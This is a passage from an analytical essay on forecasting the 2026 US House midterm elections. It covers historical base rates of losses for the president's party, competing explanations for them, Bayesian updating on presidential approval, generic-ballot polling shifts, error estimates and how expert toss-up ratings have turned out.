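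That is the largest adjustment anyone could reasonably have made to the 2026 base rate, and it still left Republicans as underdogs. Russell (2026), in *Can Republicans Avoid the Presidential Penalty in the 2026 Midterm Elections?*, also judged Republican losses likely despite the new maps. As Fisher warned, the value of a new map depends on the size and spread of the vote. Republicans redrew the Texas map to gain five seats, but Democrats gained a net one seat there in November.

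### Why the president's party loses

Forecasters can use a base rate more safely if its cause is still operating, and political scientists have proposed several causes for the president's party's midterm losses. The three exceptions help test these explanations. If an explanation also accounts for them, forecasters can use it to judge when to expect another exception.

In 1960 Angus Campbell proposed "surge and decline" as an explanation for midterm losses. A presidential campaign draws in people who seldom vote, most of whom side with the winner's party, and some of the losing party's regular supporters switch to it too. Two years later the occasional voters stay at home and the defectors return to their own party, so the president's party loses what it gained. The Brookings commentary gives examples that fit, such as the Democrats' loss of 72 seats in 1938 after Roosevelt's landslide in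 1936.

But if midterm losses reverse an earlier surge, a party that had no surge should lose few seats. In 1992, 2016 and 2024, the party that won the White House lost 10, 6 and 2 House seats, and at the following midterms it lost 54, 42 and at least 45. Campbell's theory does better with 1998 and 2002, because neither Clinton in 1996 nor Bush in 2000 brought in many new members. It would predict a small change in those years, though not the gains that occurred. It fails outright for 1934, when Democrats added seats two years after one of the largest landslides in American history.

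Lower turnout alone can't explain the losses. Between 2012 and 2014, turnout in House elections fell from 56% to 35%, and the president's party lost 13 seats. Between 2016 and 2018, turnout fell only from 57% to 48%, but the president's party lost 42 seats. Which voters stay at home matters more. Republican House candidates received 11.9 million fewer votes in 2018 than in 2016, or 19% fewer, while the Democratic vote fell by less than 2%.

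The Brookings commentary attributes this partly to Trump supporters who didn't vote when Trump wasn't on the ballot, and notes that highly educated voters, who vote more regularly, have moved towards the Democrats. If so, recent midterms should be harder for a Republican president than for a Democratic one, which fits the heavy losses in 2018 and 2026 and the light loss in 2022. This doesn't help explain the 1998 or 2002 results, when turnout was an unremarkable 38% and 37%.

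Other explanations hold that voters use the midterm to judge the president. Edward Tufte (1975) treated it as a referendum on the president's popularity and income growth. Samuel Kernell (1977) argued that this referendum is tilted against the president, because people who disapprove of the president are more likely than those who approve to vote, and to base their vote on that opinion. Robert Erikson (1988) thought voters penalized the president's party more generally. For a given House vote in the presidential year, a party did much worse at the midterm if it held the presidency than if it didn't, and surge and decline couldn't explain the difference.

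Approval ratings support the idea that midterms are a referendum on the president, especially when approval is high. Gallup found that presidents with approval above 60% saw their parties lose an average of only three seats. Both post-war gains came under such presidents. The Brookings commentary puts Clinton's approval at 66% in 1998 and Bush's at 63% in 2002.

RealClearWire (2026) looked at eight midterms since 1926 in which the president's party gained seats or had only minor losses, and found that the president was popular at seven of them. The eighth was in 1934, before regular approval polling began, but the economy grew by 10.8% that year, and voters tend to reward growth. The referendum explanation accounts for these exceptions better than the others do.

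Moderate popularity hasn't done much to protect a president's party. Gallup put Dwight Eisenhower's approval at 57% in 1958 and Gerald Ford's at 54% in 1974, and Republicans lost 48 seats each time. Ford had been in office for only about three months, though, so voters may have been judging Richard Nixon. *An Investigation into the Correlation between a Presidents Approval Rating* (2015) fitted a straight line to past midterms and estimated that a president would need about 67% approval for his party to avoid losing seats. It also found that for presidents below 50%, approval didn't help predict the size of the loss.

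In the 2022 midterm, Democrats lost only nine seats although Joe Biden's approval was about 40%. The Brookings commentary attributes the small loss to the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe v. Wade, which angered Democrats. A later Brookings article adds that many who disapproved of Biden were frustrated Democrats who would never have voted Republican.

Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal (1989) proposed that the president's party could lose seats even if voters aren't disappointed with the president. Voters whose views lie between the two parties may want each party to check the other. In a presidential year they don't know who will win the White House, so they can't tell which party to favour for Congress. By the midterm they know, and some of them switch to the opposition. This "balancing" should be strongest after a surprising presidential result, since voters who expected the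 result had already taken it into account when they voted for Congress. Kenneth Scheve and Michael Tomz (1999) followed the same voters between elections and found that moderates who had been more surprised by the presidential result were more likely to abandon the president's party at the midterm.

Seat totals fit the balancing theory less well. Ronald Reagan was expected to win in 1984, and his party lost just five seats at the next midterm. But the winners in 1964 and 1972 were equally expected to win, and their parties each lost 48. The 2000 election was about as uncertain as an election can be, so balancing predicts a heavy Republican loss in 2002, but Republicans gained seats. Democrats also gained seats in 1934, even though moderates had strong reason to check a party that controlled the presidency and both chambers.

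Balancing is similar to "thermostatic" opinion, which Rasmussen Reports describes as voters showing displeasure with the status quo by punishing the president's party. This explains why both parties tend to lose seats when they hold the presidency, but, like balancing, it gives no reason to expect the exceptions.

These causes can operate together, and 23 elections are too few to separate them cleanly. The referendum explanation is the most useful to a forecaster, because presidential approval is easy to measure in June.

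### Updating on the president's approval

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the base rate with a new piece of evidence. In odds form it is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds here are the probability that the president's party loses seats divided by the probability that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the party goes on to lose seats, divided by the probability of seeing it if the party doesn't.

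In Gallup's figures for the 20 midterms from 1946 to 2022, the president's party lost seats in 18 and gained seats in two. The president's approval was above 60% at both gains and at three of the losses. No president at or below 60% gained seats, so the raw counts would put such a president's chance of a gain at zero, but two gains are too few to support that conclusion. A common remedy is to add one imaginary case to each of the four combinations of approval and outcome, which gives 4 losses and 3 gains with high approval, and 16 losses and 1 gain with lower approval.

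The starting odds of a loss are 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is an 83% chance. Approval above 60% occurs in 4 of the 20 losses and 3 of the 4 gains, so its likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.27. Multiplying 5 by 0.27 gives odds of about 1.3 to 1, a 57% chance of a loss. For approval of 60% or lower, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.25 = 3.2, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

Those ratings were taken around the election. A June rating is weaker evidence because approval can change in the months before the vote. Barack Obama's, for example, fell from 53% in the autumn of 2009 to 45% a year later. Suppose, for illustration, that the June rating is on the same side of 60% as the November rating four times in five. The probability of high approval in June is then 0.32 when the president's party goes on to lose seats and 0.65 when it goes on to gain them.

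| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of losing seats | Chance of losing seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| Above 60% in November | 0.27 | 1.3 to 1 | 57% |
| 60% or lower in November | 3.2 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Above 60% in June | 0.49 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 60% or lower in June | 1.9 | 9.7 to 1 | 91% |

Even a very popular president's party should expect to lose seats, on the evidence available in June. If a president's approval is near 40% in June, a rise above 60% by November is so unlikely that the chance of a loss stays close to 94%. Republicans had only two seats to spare in 2026, so a loss of almost any size would end their House majority unless redistricting saved them enough seats. To call that House race a toss-up in early summer, a forecaster needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 16 in the Republicans' favour.

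The weakest number in the calculation is the 3 out of 4 for high approval before a gain, because it rests on two real elections and two imaginary ones. Gallup also chose the 60% cutoff after the results were known. Multiplying by a separate ratio for the generic ballot would make the forecast overconfident, because an unpopular president and a poor generic ballot are largely the same evidence. Polls also tend to move towards the opposition as a midterm approaches, so a forecast that includes this drift has already used part of the base rate.

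### How the base rate did when it was tested

The calculation above includes 1998 and 2002, the elections that first made high approval look like real protection against losing seats. A forecaster in 1998 had 13 post-war midterms to go on, and the president's party had lost seats in all of them. The same method would have given Democrats an 88% chance of losing seats before considering approval, and 80% after accounting for Clinton's rating above 60%. Democrats gained seats. In 2002, with 1998 added to the record, the chance of a Republican loss would have been 83% before considering approval and 67% after, and Republicans gained seats too.

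The base rate was wrong about seat losses in both 1998 and 2002, but only in 2002 would it have led to a wrong forecast of who would control the House. In 1998 the opposition Republicans already held the House, so anyone who expected the president's party to lose seats was still right that Republicans would keep control. In 2002 Republicans held the presidency and could lose only three seats without losing their House majority. The usual midterm loss would have given Democrats the House, but Republicans kept it.

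Both years had special circumstances that a forecaster could have seen in June. The Fulcrum mentions strong growth and low unemployment in 1998, along with a widespread feeling that Republicans were going too far in trying to remove Clinton. In 2002 voters had rallied to Bush after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But most midterms have something unusual about them, and a forecaster who makes an exception each time will discard a good base rate far too often.

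Debra Leiter, Mary Stegmaier and Michael Lewis-Beck used citizen forecasting, which asks people who they think will win instead of whom they will vote for. The survey company Verasight put the question to 1,000 American adults in April 2025, about 19 months before the 2026 midterms. Verasight's *In April 2025, Republicans were favored to win the House and Senate* (2026) reports that 58% expected Republicans to win the House and 56% expected them to win the Senate. The researchers wrote that the "iron law" of midterm loss "might be broken", according to the Denver Gazette's *GOP set to bust ‘iron law’ of midterm election failure*.

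The argument for taking this forecast seriously was partly that the method had predicted elections well in other countries. Respondents also expected Republicans to win despite expecting Trump's approval to fall and being gloomy about the economy, so their forecast didn't simply reflect optimism about the government. Democrats were slightly less likely than Republicans to predict that their own party would win. The researchers suggested that the Democratic Party's troubles might cancel the usual midterm penalty for the president's party.

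However, 58% of people expecting a Republican House does not mean Republicans have a 58% chance of winning it. To turn odds of 5 to 1 against Republicans into even odds, the survey result would have to be five times as likely if they were going to hold the House as if they were going to lose it. That is hard to believe, because in either case people in April 2025 were looking at a Republican Congress and a Democratic Party that had just lost. Many people also predict a win for whichever party they support. When Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters in February 2026 to set aside their preferences, more than 70% of each party's supporters still expected their own party to win the House. Overall, 44% of voters expected Republicans to win and 40% expected Democrats to.

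The early result was surprising, and the researchers rightly repeated the survey. Using four waves from September 2025 to May 2026, Leiter and Lewis-Beck (2026), in *Citizen forecasts and the 2026 US congressional midterm elections*, gave Democrats a strong probability of taking the House and called the Senate "very much up for grabs". By October more Americans expected a Democratic House than a Republican one, according to *Most Americans expect Democrats to win House, Pew survey finds* (2026). The base rate had given the same forecast in April 2025, about a year and a half before the public reached it.

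Argentina's midterm of October 2025 shows the risk of applying the American figure to other countries. President Javier Milei's party, La Libertad Avanza, won about 41% of the vote and 64 of the 127 seats at stake in the lower house, a large gain. But the parties had last contested those seats in 2021, when La Libertad Avanza was a few months old, so it had very few seats to lose and was almost certain to gain some. Its share of the vote is a fairer test, and that also rose, from about 30% in the first round of the 2023 presidential election.

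## Turning a summer polling lead into a control probability

The base rate gives the likely direction of a midterm, and a summer poll adds the size of the current lead. To turn that lead into the opposition's chance of winning the House, a forecaster needs three more numbers:

control probability = Φ((lead + expected change − required margin) ÷ standard deviation of the remaining error).

The lead is the opposition's current generic-ballot lead, and the expected change is how much that lead usually grows by November. The required margin is the national popular-vote lead that gives the opposition an even chance of a majority. The remaining error covers everything that could still make the result differ from the expected one. Φ is the normal-curve function from the first section.

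Suppose the opposition leads by 5 points and needs to win by 4 to take control, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 5 points. A forecaster who expects no change in the lead by November gets a control probability of Φ((5 − 4) ÷ 5) = Φ(0.2), or about 58%.

Democrats were in roughly this position in late July 2026. *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close*, published in the newsletter smotus, reported a five-point Democratic lead. It described the House as "on the knife's edge" because splitting the toss-up seats evenly gave Democrats 217, one short of a majority. On 3 August FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House. Most of the gap between 58% and 85% comes from the expected change in the lead and the size of the remaining error, but the current lead is also debatable.

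### Which lead, and how large a lead is enough

In early August 2026, Democrats led by about 6.5 points in Silver Bulletin's ordinary generic-ballot average. Many of those polls covered all registered voters, and Democrats were doing better among likely voters. After Silver adjusted for this, the lead was about 8 points.

Silver's midterm model, FLIPR, also estimates the national lead from polls of individual House and Senate races. Texas, for example, votes about 11 points more Republican than the country, so a Democrat who leads there by 2 points is running 13 points ahead of the state's usual partisanship. In a single race, that gap may only reflect a weak Republican candidate, but the effects of individual candidates tend to cancel out across all the polled races. Combining this estimate with the generic ballot brought the Democratic lead down to about 7 points.

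So careful people could start from a lead of 5, 6.5, 7 or 8 points within the same couple of weeks. When the expected result is close to the required margin, each extra point of lead adds about 40 ÷ σ percentage points to the chance of winning, where σ is the standard deviation. That is about 8 percentage points when σ is 5 and 13 when σ is 3. In the example above, starting from 8 points instead of 5 raises the chance from 58% to 79%.

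A party can win the popular vote and still take fewer than half the seats if it wins some districts by more than it needs and narrowly loses others. In 2026 the district lines favoured Republicans. On election day Fisher reported that FiftyPlusOne and ElectIt, a forecasting team from Harvard and Caltech, both estimated that Democrats needed to win the popular vote by about 4 points to take half the seats. In August, FiftyPlusOne had estimated 3.5 to 4 points.

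Uniform swing, the obvious way to calculate a required margin, overstated the lead Democrats needed to win the House in 2018. The method takes the last result in every district and adds the same number of points everywhere until the majority changes hands. It implied that Democrats needed 55.8% of the two-party vote, a lead of 11.6 points, but they won 235 seats with a lead of 8.6 points. Gelman (2018) published a note before the election in which the political scientist Robert Erikson explained why the method fails. Erikson expected Democrats to get about 54% of the vote, a lead of 8 points. With that expected lead, a standard deviation of 5 points and the required margin from uniform swing, the formula would have given them a 24% chance of winning control.

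Uniform swing had also failed in earlier wave elections. Even with the correct national vote, it would have predicted 16 Democratic gains in 2006 instead of the actual 30, and 48 Republican gains in 2010 instead of 63. Erikson's explanation is that parties make little effort in districts where they expect to lose, so the last result makes those districts look safer for the other party than they are. In a good year, the party recruits better candidates and campaigns harder in those districts, and it wins some of them.

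A one-point error in the required margin therefore affects the probability as much as a one-point error in the polls, so the standard deviation should allow for both.

### Polls move towards the opposition

A June lead tends to understate how well the opposition will do. The main evidence is *Balancing, Generic Polls and Midterm Congressional Elections* (Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien, 2010), which compared generic-ballot polls from different stages of midterm campaigns with the eventual vote. *Balancing* found that preferences "almost always move toward the out party" as the campaign goes on. An early draft used polls from the midterms of 1946 to 2002, according to Bafumi's *Midterm Balancing Still True?* (2006).

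*Survey Statistics*, a post on the blog where Gelman writes, sets out their equation:

vote = b₀ + b₁ × president + b₂ × polls + error.

Here "vote" and "polls" are the Democratic percentages in the election and in the generic ballot, and "president" is 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican. The researchers fitted the equation separately to polls taken at different lead times. As expected, b₂ is positive, and it changes little between early and late polls. The president's coefficient, b₁, is negative, so the president's party does worse than its polls suggest. It is large for early polls and shrinks towards zero by election day, so knowing the president's party helps a forecaster a great deal in the spring but adds little in November, when the polls already reflect it.

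Erikson's 2018 note turns this into a rule of thumb for mid-spring polls, which is to halve the lead and then add 4 points for the opposition. In the equation, b₂ is 0.5 and b₁ is −2, because a 2-point shift in vote share changes the lead by 4 points.

FiftyPlusOne uses a simpler correction. It measured how far the national margin moved towards the opposition in the midterms from 1998 to 2022, and found a shift of 3 points over the whole election cycle and 1.7 points from 30 July onwards. It adds the remaining shift to the opposition's current lead, so a 5-point lead on 30 July becomes an expected win by 6.7 points.

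| Opposition's lead in the polls | Expected result, Erikson's rule for mid-spring | Expected result, FiftyPlusOne's shift from 30 July |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 10 | 13.7 |

The two methods give nearly the same result for a 5-point lead, but this is partly coincidence. Erikson's rule moves every lead towards 8 points, so it reduces leads larger than that, whereas FiftyPlusOne's method shifts every lead by the same amount.

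With the 1.7-point shift, the chance in the example rises from 58% to Φ((6.7 − 4) ÷ 5) = Φ(0.54), or about 71%. Because more of the campaign remains in early June, a forecaster working then might reasonably use a shift of 1.7 to 3 points, which gives a chance of 71% to 79%.

Bafumi and colleagues favor the balancing theory from the previous section as the explanation for this shift. People who answer a poll in spring have hardly thought about Congress, and some of them decide only later that they want a check on the president. Bafumi and colleagues reject the explanation that voters become more disappointed with the president as the campaign goes on, because presidents don't typically become less popular during midterm campaigns. Bafumi conceded that their interpretation was open to challenge and invited critics to offer another one. A forecaster can use the shift without knowing which explanation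 is right.

### Change before election day, and the polls' final miss

Two different things make up the remaining error. Opinion can change between the forecast and the election, and even the last polls can be wrong about opinion on the day. Silver calls the first "drift" and the second "Election Day error", and in 2026 he began modelling them separately. If they are independent, their variances add:

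σ = √(drift² + final miss²).

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points for the final miss and 4 for drift. The total, σ, is then √(9 + 16), or 5, as in the example. Drift shrinks to zero by election day, but the final miss remains, so σ never falls below 3.

If opinion moves a little each day and the daily movements are unrelated, the standard deviation of drift grows with the square root of the number of days left. FiftyPlusOne uses a curve of this kind for its shared errors, fitted to the model's past mistakes. Suppose the example's 4 points of drift cover the 155 days from 1 June to 3 November 2026. Halfway through, in mid-August, drift is still 2.8 points and σ is 4.1. A month before the election, σ is about 3.5. Because σ falls by less than a point in the first half of the campaign, a forecaster who waits from June to August will usually not get a much clearer picture.

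The table shows the chance of winning for a 5-point lead and a required margin of 4.

| Standard deviation of remaining error | No expected shift | 1.7-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 58% | 71% |
| 4 points | 60% | 75% |
| 3 points | 63% | 82% |

Only the forecasts that assume no shift could be called toss-ups. Kent's "chances about even" includes 58% and has 60% as its upper limit, but the narrower American intelligence standard excludes both. None of the published bands in the first section includes 71%. Expecting a shift raises the probability more than extra precision does. The shift alone adds 13 percentage points, while reducing σ from 5 points to 3 without a shift adds only 5.

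The right-hand column assumes that the expected result stays at 6.7 points, so the polls have to move as predicted. If the opposition party's lead instead stays at 5 points until the eve of the election, its chance of winning control falls from 71% in summer to 63%, because no time is left for the expected gain.

This happened on a small scale in 2014, when Republicans were the opposition. Bafumi, Erikson and Wlezien (2014), in *National polls and district information point to a 10 seat GOP midterm*, first forecast 248 Republican seats from polls taken five and six months before the election. When they substituted polls from the last 60 days, the forecast fell to 244, because the polls had moved towards Republicans less than expected. Republicans won 247, so the early forecast was slightly closer, but one election is weak evidence of whether early or late forecasts are generally better.

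### What "about 4 points" means

FiftyPlusOne gives its 6.7-point prediction "a margin of error of about 4 points" and doesn't define the term. If the 4 points are one standard deviation, the chance in the example is 75%. If they are half the width of a 95% range, as is usual for a poll, the standard deviation is about 2 points and the chance is 91%.

Silver clearly uses "margin of error" in its usual sense of 1.96 standard deviations. He writes that a candidate with a 3-point lead wins 88% of the time if the margin of error is 5 points and 72% of the time if it is 10. Both figures are correct under that definition. If 5 points were one standard deviation, the first figure would be 73%.

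FiftyPlusOne's August forecast had Democrats winning the popular vote by 7 points, "plus or minus 5", with an 85% chance of a majority, which required a margin of about 3.75 points. On a normal curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. Five points is 1.6 times that, so "plus or minus 5" should cover about 90% of outcomes. If "about 4 points" also describes a 90% range, the standard deviation is about 2.4 points and the chance in the example is 87%.

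This inference relies on rounded numbers, and the model has fatter tails than a normal curve, but 4 points is probably not a standard deviation. Treating it as one would produce a more cautious forecast than FiftyPlusOne intended.

For 2014, Bafumi and colleagues used polls taken nearly half a year before the election to forecast that Democrats would win 47.5% of the two-party vote, with a 95% range from 44.7% to 50.3%. This implies a standard deviation of about 2.9 points in the lead.

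The 2026 result suggests that the example's standard deviation of 5 points is not too wide, although these figures make it look that way. Democrats won by about 14 points, 7 more than FiftyPlusOne had expected in August. An error that large should happen about one time in 40 if the standard deviation is 3.1 points, and about one time in six if it is 5. One election isn't enough to choose between the two, but it is a good reason not to go as low as 3 points in early summer.

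### Counting the same history twice

Someone who took the 71% as what the polls imply, and then adjusted it for the president's party's tendency to lose seats, would get 94%. As the previous section showed, the president's party lost enough seats to erase a House majority that had two seats to spare in 20 of the 23 midterms from 1934 to 2022, which gives odds of 20 to 3. A 71% chance is odds of about 2.4 to 1, and multiplying the two gives about 16 to 1, or 94%.

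That calculation uses the same evidence twice. The 1.7-point shift is an average over seven of those 23 midterms, and it is above zero because the president's party usually loses ground. A forecaster who adds the shift has already used the base rate. Multiplying by the base rate as well is like including the president's coefficient twice in Bafumi and colleagues' equation.

Erikson's rule makes the overlap easy to see, because it can be written in two ways:

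lead ÷ 2 + 4 = ½ × lead + ½ × 8.

The left side of the equation takes the polls and adds a bonus for the opposition. The right side averages the polls with a typical midterm in which the opposition wins by 8 points. These are the same calculation, so a forecaster can use either method but shouldn't apply both.

The models avoid counting the midterm effect twice in different ways. FiftyPlusOne adds the shift only to its polling forecast. Its fundamentals forecast uses five facts about each seat and its candidates, none of which is the president's party. In FLIPR, the midterm effect is part of a separate estimate of the national vote, which Silver bases on presidential approval, the previous House vote, political polarization and whether the election is a midterm. In early August 2026, this estimate was a Democratic win by 8.5 points, while FLIPR's estimate of their current lead was about 7.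 The model moves the 7 slightly towards 8.5 rather than adding the two numbers, and the adjustment fades to zero by election day.

Adjusting for likely voters can cause double counting. The opposition's supporters are often keener to vote, and pollsters traditionally switch from registered to likely voters in the autumn, so part of the movement in past polls may come from that switch. If a likely-voter adjustment has already raised the lead from 6.5 to 8 points, adding a historical shift measured on unadjusted polls could count some of the opposition's advantage twice. The shift and the lead should come from polls with the same adjustments.

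A forecaster should also account for new district lines, because a redrawn map changes the margin a party needs to win control, and neither the current polls nor their past movement reflects that change.

### Fundamentals early, polls late

Models rely on fundamentals early in the campaign because early polls have more error. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight for the polls is

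σ_f² ÷ (σ_p² + σ_f²),

where σ_p and σ_f are the standard deviations of the polling and fundamentals errors. Suppose the fundamentals have a standard deviation of 4 points throughout, while the polls improve from 5 points in June to 3 by November. The polls then get 39% of the weight in June and 64% in November. The June blend has a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, smaller than either estimate's own. In practice the gain is smaller, because the same surprise can make both estimates wrong.

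FiftyPlusOne applies this principle seat by seat, giving polls much more weight in a race with a dozen recent polls than in a race with none. By election day, its House forecast is typically about 50% polls, 40% fundamentals and 10% expert ratings. Four months earlier, fundamentals have the most weight.

Logan Phillips, who runs the site Race to the WH, uses a similar schedule for the national vote. In *How the House Forecast Works*, Phillips gives the generic ballot about 25% of the weight early on and up to 75% in the final weeks. Most of the early weight goes to the opposition's average popular-vote lead in midterms since 1978, which is 4.43 points. The rest goes to the results of elections held since the last general election.

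A blend like this doesn't always help the opposition. If we leave out those other elections and give the 5-point lead a quarter of the weight, the expected result is 0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 4.43, or about 4.6 points. With a required margin of 4 and a standard deviation of 5, the opposition's chance of winning control is about 55%, which is a toss-up by any of the standards in the first section. With FiftyPlusOne's shift, the same lead gave a 71% chance.

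The disagreement is about what a typical midterm looks like for a party in this position. Phillips' 4.43 points is an average across popular and unpopular presidents. Silver's 8.5 points was high mainly because of Donald Trump's very poor approval rating, and Erikson's rule also implies a typical result of 8. For a party that already leads by 5 points under an unpopular president, the higher figures seem more relevant. Bafumi and colleagues also estimated the effects of the polls and the president's party together, which is closer to what a forecaster needs in June, an estimate of what usually happens next given this lead and this president.

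### From the national vote to 435 seats

The formula treats the House as a single contest with a known required margin. FiftyPlusOne and Silver Bulletin instead forecast every seat and add up the results.

Most House districts never have a public poll, so FiftyPlusOne first estimates what a poll would show in each one. It starts with the generic ballot and how the district voted for president relative to the country, then adjusts for incumbents using the districts that do have polls. To forecast November's result, it adds the national shift and allows for about 5 points of further change within each race. For seats without polls, it adds another error range of about 9 points.

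The second forecast, based on fundamentals, depends most on how the district voted in the last two presidential elections, with 80% of the weight on the more recent one. Incumbency, experience in elected office, fundraising and an incumbent's past performance have smaller effects. A third forecast converts expert ratings into margins, after correcting for the raters' caution about the national mood.

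FLIPR uses similar inputs but comes in three versions. Lite uses only polls, Classic adds fundamentals and Deluxe adds expert ratings. For a district with few polls, FLIPR uses polls from places with similar politics, populations and geography. If Democrats are beating expectations in small-town Midwestern districts, for example, it raises its estimate for Democrats in a similar Iowa district. FLIPR also combines a detailed set of fundamentals, including scandals and party loyalty, with a simple set that includes only the generic ballot and the district's partisanship. The simple set now gets almost half the weight in many congressional races, because voters split their tickets less than they used to.

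Both models then run their simulations, adding shared and seat-level errors to the forecasts each time. The shared errors hardly change the expected number of seats, but they make the range much wider.

To see how much wider, suppose 50 seats are coin-flips and the rest are certain. If the 50 were independent, the standard deviation of the number of wins would be √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 3.5 seats, and a 90% range would be about 12 seats wide. FiftyPlusOne's August range for Democrats was 211 to 253, which is 42 seats wide. Its figures imply that each point of the national vote shifted nearly 4 seats, since Democrats would win 230 with a 7-point lead and about 218 with a lead just under 4. A national error of 3 points therefore moves about 11 seats in the same direction. A model with independent seats would give a 40-seat swing almost no chance, but FiftyPlusOne notes that the United States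 has one every decade or so.

Shared error also makes the House and Senate outcomes correlated. FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats an 85% chance of winning the House and 55% of winning the Senate. If the two outcomes were independent, Democrats would win both chambers 47% of the time and Republicans would hold both 7% of the time. In the simulations, the figures were 53% and 12%, because a party that loses one chamber through a national error often loses the other too.

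When the expected result is the same, a wider range of likely outcomes lowers the favourite's chance of winning. FiftyPlusOne ran its model on the data available at the same point in 2018 and got an expected result of 230 Democratic seats, the same as in 2026. But the 2018 range was wider, at 201 to 264 seats, and the Democrats' chance of a majority was 76%, compared with 85% in 2026. FiftyPlusOne attributes the difference mostly to which seats were competitive, and partly to a smaller error in 2026 because voters are now more firmly attached to their parties.

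### An environment that settles earlier

Silver found the same trend when he reviewed his model for 2026. The national picture now "locks in" earlier, so the generic ballot is more informative months before the election. He too attributes this to polarization, because fewer voters are willing to change sides between August and November.

On its own, this makes a summer lead more predictive. If the drift in the example falls from 4 points to 2, the total standard deviation falls from 5 points to √(4 + 9), or about 3.6, and the chance rises from 71% to 77%.

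But an electorate that moves less may also move less towards the opposition. If the expected shift halves as well, from 1.7 points to 0.85, the chance is Φ(1.85 ÷ 3.6), or about 70%, almost the same as before. A forecaster who cites polarization as a reason for greater confidence should therefore consider whether the old shift still applies. Silver's own model partly accounts for this. He says the estimate towards which FLIPR nudges the current lead has become somewhat less useful as the generic ballot has grown more stable.

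Voters making up their minds earlier doesn't reduce the error in the final polls, because polls can be wrong all year even when opinion is stable. In 2020 the generic ballot polls had Democrats ahead by about 7 points, and they won the House vote by 3.

### A shift estimated from seven midterms

FiftyPlusOne's 1.7 points is an average over only seven midterms, from 1998 to 2022. If the shift varies across midterms with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average has a standard error of 4 ÷ √7, or about 1.5 points. On that evidence alone, the true average could easily be zero.

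The draft by Bafumi and colleagues adds evidence from 15 midterms. In its analysis of early polls, the coefficient for the president's party was clearly different from zero. Only two of those midterms, 1998 and 2002, are also among FiftyPlusOne's seven, so the two results are largely separate. However, most of the earlier elections took place when many voters supported one party for president and the other for Congress, so polls may not behave the same way now.

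The rule has also failed badly at least once. In 2002 the same equation implied that Democrats, then the opposition, would probably win the House, but they lost seats. Bafumi called this a "sobering forecasting failure" but maintained that the opposition almost always gains strength during the year. Adding the usual shift toward the opposition that summer would have increased the forecast's error.

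With a small sample, it is sensible to shrink the estimated shift rather than discard it. Setting the shift to zero is also an assumption, and it fits the record worse than a positive shift does. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the full 1.7-point shift gives the opposition a 75% chance of control, half of it gives 68%, and no shift gives 60%. Calling a 5-point lead a toss-up therefore requires rejecting nearly all of the historical movement.

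In 2026 the polls moved in the expected direction. FiftyPlusOne had Democrats ahead by about 6 points in early August, and ElectIt estimated their lead at 8.8 points on election day. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, but a shift of 2 or 3 points is close to what the earlier midterms suggested. The final polls then understated the Democrats' winning margin by about 5 points, which was more than the polls had moved since August.

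## Seats that experts rate as toss-ups, and how they fall

Many people follow a midterm by counting rated seats instead of using a model, though models also give such ratings a small weight. On 18 September 2026 the Cook Political Report rated 206 House seats as at least leaning Democratic, 208 as at least leaning Republican and 21 as toss-ups. This count suggests an even contest for the 218 seats needed for a majority only if the toss-ups split roughly in half, which they seldom do.

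### What the raters mean by the label

The three best-known raters are Cook, Sabato's Crystal Ball and Inside Elections, whose ratings appear in the newspaper Roll Call. According to its own description, quoted in beSpacific's *2026 CPR House Race Ratings*, Cook considers a district's political makeup, the candidates, the state and national climate, and interviews with candidates and campaign professionals. It then rates the seat on a seven-step scale from Solid Democratic to Solid Republican. Cook Political Report's *House* (2018) defines a Lean seat as one that is competitive but where one party has an advantage, and a Toss-Up as one where "either party has a good chance of winning".

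That definition doesn't mention 50%. In another article, the Cook Political Report warns against assuming that toss-ups will split evenly between the parties. In each of twelve election cycles, one party won between 54% and 100% of them. Different parties can also win most of the toss-ups in each chamber, as in 2010, when Republicans won 66% of those in the House and Democrats won 71% of those in the Senate.

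Inside Elections has an extra rating, Tilt, between Toss-up and Lean. Because it rates seats with a slight favourite as Tilt, its toss-ups ought to be closer to even chances than Cook's. Shortly before the 2018 midterm, for example, it moved Florida's 26th district from Tilts Republican to Toss-up (Gonzales, McKinless and Banks, 2018, *25 Race Ratings Changes Less Than a Week Before Midterms*).

The Crystal Ball rates some seats as toss-ups during the campaign, but it picked a winner in every House seat just before the 2024 and 2026 elections. It may have a favourite even while it rates a seat as a toss-up. In early September 2026, Kondik gave his best guess for each of five Senate toss-ups but argued that all five should stay in that category.

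The Cook Political Report's final ratings look well calibrated. Ethan Jasny, a former Cook intern, collected them for more than 10,000 elections since 1984. The favourite won about 94% of Lean races and 97% of Likely ones, and the parties split the toss-ups almost evenly. But as Jasny points out, a rater could call every remotely competitive race a toss-up, almost never be wrong, and still get an even split in the long run. The number of toss-ups does vary a lot. Cook had 93 in its final House ratings of 1992, compared with 18 in 2026.

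An even split over 40 years is also little help in predicting any one election, because a year when Democrats win nearly all the toss-ups cancels out one when Republicans do. Forecasters need to know whether they can predict which party will win most of the toss-ups in a given year. In a midterm, the obvious thing to check is which party holds the presidency.

### Two-thirds of midterm toss-ups go to the opposition

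G. Elliott Morris, who built FiftyPlusOne's model, checked this in *The race raters are lowballing the Democrats* (2026), using the model's database of old ratings. He took each House seat's rating 45 days before the 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022 midterms and recoded it as favouring either the president's party or the opposition. The table shows how Cook's ratings turned out.

| Cook's rating 45 days before the midterm | Seats | Won by the president's party |
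|---|---|---|
| Safe for the president's party | 311 | 100% |
| Likely president's party | 69 | 88% |
| Leaning to the president's party | 86 | 78% |
| Toss-up | 131 | 33% |
| Leaning to the opposition | 37 | 5% |
| Likely opposition | 73 | 0% |
| Safe for the opposition | 395 | 0% |

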